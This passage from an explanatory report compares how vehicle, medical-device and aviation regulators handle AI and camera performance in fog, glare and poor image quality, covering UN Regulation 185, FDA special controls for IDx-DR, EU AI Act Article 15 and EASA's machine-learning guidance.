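On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice because the rules fall under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the vote under a 1958 agreement was unanimous, with more than half of the agreement's 62 parties taking part. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. They were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under that agreement.

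The 1958 version is UN Regulation No. 185, and the 1998 version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The UN notified governments of it on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an effective date roughly a month after the vote, which does not match the treaty notice.

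Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the main duties in the January draft:

- Manufacturers must run a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle, and auditors must be able to check it.
- They must show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
- They must submit a safety case.
- They must monitor vehicles in use and report significant safety events.
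- Each vehicle must record data relevant to safety.

The last two duties could supply some of the evidence missing from the Tesla investigation. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a recommendation that the data recorder make a time-stamped record each time a car leaves its ODD or begins a fallback. These records would show how often fog or glare takes cars outside their ODD, although a car that failed to detect the fog would not record the exit.

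#### Weather limits and leaving the ODD

The draft requires manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including the weather and lighting it covers, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It also states that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. It sets no quantitative performance requirements, such as a minimum detection range or a visibility below which the car must stop.

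A change in the weather can take a car outside its ODD during a journey. The regulators call the safer state it should then reach a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, to clarify the guidance on this condition. Systems with and without a human who can take over "must aim to bring the ADS vehicle to a stop in a safe location" after an ODD exit, while obeying traffic rules. The qualification "aim to" is sensible because a car in sudden fog may have no safe place to stop within reach.

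*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes how a safety case could cover such an exit, using the example of automated lorries that drive between depots. The developer has to support the claims that the lorry measures the conditions correctly, recognises when they are outside its limits, and then carries out a safe manoeuvre. For fog, the first claim is probably the hardest to support, because cameras do not measure visibility reliably.

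Regulators are still working on the details. In September 2026, the UK submitted open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including what the system must do and record after it leaves its ODD. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed stricter rules for handing control to a person. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the car would have to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there was too little time for a handover. That would help in a fog bank, where a car at motorway speed can cover more than 100 metres before an average driver responds.

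A European Commission proposal for the guidance would also let authorities run confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An authority could therefore put a car approved only for clear weather into artificial fog and check whether it stops. The proposal also permits virtual tests, but their reliability would depend on how realistic the simulated fog is.

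#### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes the same standard for Great Britain, where a car will need a separate authorisation after type approval. Participants in the department's workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some of whom wanted a more ambitious one.

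In fog, the phrase has at least two reasonable meanings. If it describes behaviour, the car should slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see, as a careful driver would. With the braking figures above and a detection range of 40 metres, the maximum speed would be 69 km/h. If the phrase describes results, the car should crash no more often than careful drivers do in the same fog. To check that, regulators would need crash rates and mileage by weather, which companies rarely publish.

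The UK consultation cites Waymo's finding that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. This figure combines all conditions, so the result could be worse in a rare one.

The guidance may not settle how to apply the benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers could choose among several approaches, none presumed better, and would explain how they apply the benchmark. A manufacturer could then choose the approach that suits its car, and the approval authority would have to judge whether that approach was adequate.

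### Driver assistance and the American system

The new UN rules do not apply to systems that a driver must supervise, such as Tesla's FSD in its current form. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers these systems in countries that apply it. Under the regulation, they "support – but do not replace – a driver". A fully automated system must be able to handle every situation reasonably expected in its ODD without the driver, whereas an assistance system can leave part of the task to the driver, who must keep watching the road.

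The two regulations therefore impose different duties for low sun. An automated car has to cope with it, avoid it or reach a mitigated risk condition. An assistance system can warn the driver and hand over control, which helps only if the warning comes in time and the driver can see better than the camera.

In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no regulator approves the vehicles before sale. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect. According to Sidley, there was still no federal regulation for automated driving systems in early 2026. A new hazard may therefore be discovered only after cars are on the road, as in the Tesla investigation. However, a recall can address a failure that no regulator thought to test for.

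The American vote for the UN rules does not make them US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't adopt the text. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, whereas the UN text relies on judgement about a safety case.

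NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. It could improve the evidence that companies collect, but a company could still sell a car without a safety case.

### Tests that specify the conditions

The US has a precise test for pedestrian braking at night. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. In its pedestrian tests, a car must avoid contact with a dummy in daylight of at least 2,000 lux and, with its headlamps on, in darkness of at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon.

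This deals with one of the conditions that most damage camera performance, but the same rule excludes others from the test. Testers do not run it in rain or when fog or smoke affects visibility. In daylight, they also avoid driving within 25 degrees of directly towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. A car could pass every test and still be unable to detect a pedestrian in the kind of glare at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

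As issued, FMVSS 127 gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme that rates new cars, also tests whether they brake for pedestrians by day and night. Its ratings are not legally binding, but a poor one can hurt sales. The protocols that took effect in 2026 divide the rating into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety, and they test crash avoidance in more varied situations than before. Under the earlier braking protocols, testers needed dry weather and visibility of more than 1 km, which by definition excludes fog. They also avoided driving directly towards or away from the sun.

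One reason for these exclusions is that a test has to give the same result in another laboratory. Low sun changes within minutes, and natural fog is rarely uniform. Artificial fog and lamps are easier to control, though they may not affect every sensor as the real conditions do.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires a declared forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a car that drives itself at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, the hypothetical car above needs 31 metres to stop on a dry road and about 43 metres if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², so the required range leaves a small margin even in rain. Manufacturers must also have a strategy, such as slowing down, for conditions that shorten the range, but they choose the strategy.

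The regulation also requires a following distance of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h, according to its text on Lexploria, a legal database. For situations without a set figure, it applies the standard of a competent and careful driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls such general duties "soft" requirements because the regulation provides no strict metric for judging them.

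### Process or numbers?

Japan's representative told the World Forum that Regulation 185 depends more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

There are good reasons to use process-based rules instead of fixed numerical limits. A visibility of 100 metres describes how far a person can see, but the same fog may barely affect a radar. No single number covers glare, a dirty lens and snow. Developers can also tune a system to a published test, much as training on similar simulated corruptions can inflate a model's score on ImageNet-C. A process-based rule also requires manufacturers to consider conditions that the regulators never listed.

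This approach relies heavily on the assessor, which is a disadvantage because the manufacturer chooses the operational design domain (ODD), the acceptance criterion and the tests, and an authority may lack the staff or data to challenge those choices. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because one lenient approval can give the manufacturer access to the market in many countries.

Some later changes have made the guidance less numerical. One Commission proposal concerned whether a manufacturer had tested a fallback response enough. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the revised text no longer refers to statistical methods for judging sample size. Instead, the manufacturer would explain which scenarios it chose and how many. In another paper, the UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

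China's representative said that the country's rules build on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

A rule about stopping distance would avoid most of the objections to a visibility threshold. The car would have to keep its speed v low enough that

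v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

where t is its reaction time, a is the braking that the road allows and D is its current detection range. Regulators would not have to choose a type of sensor or ban driving below a certain visibility. They would specify the objects that the car must detect, such as a child in dark clothes, and measure D in several densities of fog and angles of sun. A car with better sensors could then legally drive faster than one with worse sensors.

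Such a rule would give assessors a minimum to check and turn "competent and careful" into a speed they can calculate. It would not replace the safety case. The car would still need to estimate its detection range at each moment, which current monitors cannot do reliably, and the formula does not protect a pedestrian who steps out at the last second.

Any numerical rule would also need a common way to describe the weather. The UN working group lists a standard vocabulary for the ODD among the subjects missing from the first version of the rules. Until there is one, two manufacturers can both exclude "dense fog" when one means a visibility of 50 metres and the other means 200.

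## What do medical-device and aviation regulators require?

Medical-device regulators generally require manufacturers to say which equipment their software works with, test it on images from that equipment and warn users about poor images. They rarely set a minimum accuracy on blurred images or limit the share of images a system may refuse. Europe's aviation regulator is still writing its rules for neural networks. No such network appears to be approved to guide a passenger aircraft to a runway by camera.

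### How the FDA handles image quality

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises each device for a stated intended use, which works much like a car's ODD. The intended use describes the patients, the users and often the machine that takes the images. If a model fails on photographs from handheld cameras, the manufacturer can exclude those cameras from the intended use and doesn't have to show that the model works with them. Patients are then protected only if clinics follow the label.

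Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A new type of device has no equivalent, so the FDA can write "special controls" for it, which later devices of the same type must also meet. The FDA did this for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken at primary care clinics. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

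### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer's trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who photographed the participants' eyes had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded those pictures to provide the correct answers.

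IDx-DR has its own degradation monitor, which checks focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view before the system makes a diagnosis. If the images fail these checks, it tells the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. If retaken images also fail, it recommends eye drops to dilate the pupils. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and 23.6% needed the drops.

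| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients with gradable images | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | – |

The sensitivity estimate beat its 85% target, but the interval extends below that, so the true sensitivity may fall short. The first two results are corrected because the trial deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Before correction, IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't.

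Those counts leave out 33 patients for whom IDx-DR gave no result but whose images the reading centre could grade. Ten of them had the disease. If all 33 see a specialist who diagnoses them correctly, the programme finds 183 of 208 cases, or 88%, but specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3% because 23 people without the disease are also referred. If none of them sees a specialist, the programme finds only 83% of cases. The missing results therefore had a limited effect here. Google's system rejected more than a fifth of images in the Thai clinics, but that figure counts images, whereas the IDx-DR figure counts patients who still had no result after repeat photographs and pupil-dilating drops.

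Another 40 patients had no usable grading from the reading centre. Of the 73 patients left out for either reason, 48% had a clouded or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of those included. The trial therefore provides weaker evidence for people with cataracts.

An almost identical version of the system had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop partly to poorer photographs taken by newly trained staff, but also to a stricter reference standard and a less selective choice of patients. It is therefore unknown how much of the drop was due to image quality.

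*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the system with an ophthalmologist's examination in ordinary use. The system performed best on severe retinopathy, with a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%. Both measures fell at every level of disease when the researchers included patients who had no picture or one that the system could not analyse.

### The special controls

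eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* reproduces the federal rule that now covers retinal diagnostic software. Several of its requirements concern image quality. The manufacturer must:

- document how the camera's characteristics affect performance, and set minimum specifications;
- test the device in the conditions where people will use it, and measure how its results vary with the operator and the camera;
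- provide training in taking good images, and test how the training affects users' performance;
- explain on the label how to obtain good images, and warn about what can spoil them.

The manufacturer also needs a good reason to treat several images of one patient as independent tests. This guards against the same mistake as counting video frames separately.

IDx met the camera requirement by naming a single model, the Topcon NW400. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, describes a study of how much the results varied when three operators using two cameras photographed 24 patients ten times each. IDx-DR gave no result for five of the 240 sets of images, and its results for 23 of the 24 patients never changed. This is good evidence of consistency, but both cameras were the same model and the patients had already been through the imaging procedure once, so the study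 doesn't show how IDx-DR would perform with another camera model or on eyes that are hard to photograph.

The label also includes instructions for when the system gives no result. If this happens even after eye drops, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract and should see an eye specialist. Clinics that follow the label therefore don't treat a missing result as a healthy one.

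The rule sets no minimum sensitivity and no limit on how many images a system can refuse. The targets of 85% and 82.5% were set for this trial only, after discussion with the FDA. A later retinal system could refuse far more images and still meet the written controls, although FDA reviewers might object.

#### Scans and X-rays

The FDA has written similar rules for some radiology software. A 2020 rule, listed in the eCFR as *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, covers programs that help doctors judge whether a lesion may be cancer. The test data must include enough cases to estimate performance, with a confidence interval, for each important subgroup, including images acquired in different ways. The label must name the compatible imaging hardware and describe when the device may fail, such as when image quality is poor.

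The rule doesn't specify how narrow the confidence interval must be. Suppose the software finds 45 of 50 cancers in images from one scanner. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so the software could be ten points less sensitive on that scanner than on another without the difference showing up in the test.

A general warning about poor images also leaves the clinician to decide which images are too poor. Clinicians can't judge this reliably when a model fails on images that look acceptable to a person, as the pathology model did with slightly blurred slides. A more useful label would state the blur or noise level at which sensitivity starts to fall.

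### What the public summaries leave out

A hospital that wants to know how a device performs on its own scanner usually has to rely on what the manufacturer and regulator publish. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 46.7% of their published summaries gave the size of the test sample, and 4.5% described the patients' demographics. Only 18.4% gave the study locations, without which a summary can't give results for each site.

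In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* checked the package inserts of approved radiology products for results by scanner manufacturer and by hospital. The inserts for three products (15%) reported differences between scanner manufacturers, and none gave results by hospital. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer.

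These counts don't show how often manufacturers publish separate results for good and poor images, which would answer the question most directly. Manufacturers may also have run tests and submitted the results to the FDA confidentially, but hospitals can't use those unpublished results. Evidence that the devices help patients is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found almost none among the devices authorised by December 2025.

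### New FDA guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers AI devices from design to use. According to law firms' summaries, the FDA recommends that manufacturers validate performance across representative patients and explain the device's limitations to users. The FDA also expects monitoring after release for problems such as drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Drift is a gradual change in the images or patients that can make a model less accurate, and a new scanner or an ageing camera can cause it.

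The document is still a draft. The FDA had earlier listed it as a second-tier priority, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version will be a recommendation, though manufacturers usually follow FDA guidance because it describes what reviewers expect.

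Guidance on planned model changes is further along. The FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024 and another final version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. A manufacturer can submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. For example, it could retrain a model on noisier scans.

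Such plans could let developers correct a weakness sooner, but a model that improves on blurred images may get worse on others. A June 2026 rule in the eCFR, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, partly addresses this problem for software that takes measurements from scans. The manufacturer must assess the risks of each planned change, publish a version history and tell users how the software currently performs.

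In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. The request created no new duties. In August 2026 it asked for views on monitoring again, this time for devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Monitoring is difficult because a clinic often doesn't learn the correct diagnosis for months, if at all. But it can count refused images every day, and a sudden rise at one site could reveal a dirty lens or an untrained operator.

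### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU regulates medical AI under two laws. Its Medical Devices Regulation requires software to perform reliably for its intended use. For most diagnostic software, an authorised assessment organisation, called a "notified body", must check this. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the political agreement of May 2026 kept medical devices under both laws, settling a long dispute.

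Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Manufacturers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

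For a retinal system, a badly focused photograph would probably count as such a circumstance. A manufacturer could respond with a quality check and a referral procedure, much as IDx did. But Article 15's terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" set no numerical threshold, and the article doesn't require results for each scanner. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Delays in preparing them are one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives for changing the AI Act.

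That regulation postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For other high-risk uses, such as recruitment, the new date is 2 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, machinery received an exemption from the AI Act's direct requirements, but medical devices did not.

Manufacturers will go through a single assessment procedure for both laws. However, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act and that one extra year may not be enough.

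The duties could still change before 2028. The European Commission can now limit an AI Act requirement where device law already gives equal protection. In December 2025 it proposed a separate revision of the device rules that might remove most medical AI from the high-risk duties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). The May agreement kept medical AI under those duties, but it concerned only the AI Act, not the proposed revision.

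### Finding a runway by camera

Airliners can land automatically in dense fog because the certified systems generally follow radio beams from the airport, which fog barely affects. A camera that recognises the runway could provide an independent check, or help aircraft land at airports without the radio equipment.

Neural networks are particularly difficult for aviation regulators because engineers normally trace each part of an aircraft's software back to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for the millions of numbers inside a network. Testing alone can't show that a network is safe enough either. On large aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must generally occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A network therefore needs other safeguards to keep its mistakes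 from directly causing a crash.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying the problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera systems for aircraft. Their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), used camera-based landing guidance as an example. They continued that work in a second project, which ran until May 2021. EASA then published guidance for machine learning in aviation and issued the second version in March 2024. Three parts of EASA's approach apply directly to image corruption.

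#### An ODD for the network

The developer first defines an operational design domain for the learned component, separate from the conditions in which the aircraft can fly. For example, an aircraft may fly at night even if its runway detector works only by day. The developer then has to address what happens at the boundary of the component's domain, as with ISO 21448 for cars.

In this invented example, the detector covers daylight approaches to paved runways at about 3 degrees in visibility of at least 5 km. At a height of 60 metres, where pilots on a standard instrument approach typically decide whether to land, the aircraft is roughly 860 metres from the start of the runway. By the fog equation, the runway keeps about 60% of its contrast at that distance if visibility is 5 km. If visibility is 600 metres, it keeps about 1%, so no amount of training would let this camera replace the radio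 beam in fog.

#### Data that cover the ODD

The developer also has to show that the training and test data cover the whole ODD in realistic proportions. Covering each condition separately isn't enough, because a dataset could include hazy approaches and approaches into low sun but none with both.

Suppose the developer divides the ODD into five distances, three approach angles, three sideways positions, four levels of visibility, four sun positions and three states of the runway surface. That makes 2,160 combinations. At ten images each, the developer would need 21,600 images, and many more to cover ten different airports for each combination. Testing on airports outside the training data also matters, because a network may have learned the surroundings of particular runways.

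LARD, a public dataset from 2023 for detecting runways during landing, shows why developers turn to simulation. Most of its images are synthetic views made with Google Earth, and a smaller set comes from videos of real landings. With the synthetic views, developers can control distance and angle, and software can label the runway's corners automatically because the camera's position is known. But satellite pictures taken in clear weather don't supply real fog, rain on the windscreen or glare from a wet runway. As with driving models, developers would need to check their simulations against real conditions.

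#### Monitoring in flight

In flight, the system should check that its inputs are still within the ODD and alert the pilots if they are not. It could also compare the runway's position in the image with the position from satellite navigation. A mismatch would give the pilots a reason not to trust the camera.

Aircraft have a better fallback than cars in one respect, because pilots can abandon the landing, climb away and try again or go to another airport. But they need the warning in time. At 140 knots on a 3-degree path, an aircraft descends by almost 4 metres a second, so it loses about 15 metres of height if a monitor takes four seconds to recognise fog. Needless warnings are also a problem, since each abandoned landing burns fuel and adds work for the pilots and air traffic control.

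#### EASA's 2025 proposal

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and opened them to comment for three months. On its page, EASA describes them as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. Medical devices will have to meet Article 15 directly, but EASA turns it into its own specifications for aviation.

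Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A runway detector that advises the pilots could fit within those levels, but a system that lands the aircraft without human oversight would not. The proposal is also generic, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply it to the rules for each field of aviation. The first therefore doesn't specify what a runway detector must achieve before an airliner can carry it.

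In 2020, Airbus completed a series of test flights in which an airliner took off and landed automatically using image recognition. Certification requires more than a successful trial. The automatic landing systems in service today rely mainly on radio or satellite signals. Certified camera systems help pilots see through haze, but the pilots still have to recognise the runway themselves.
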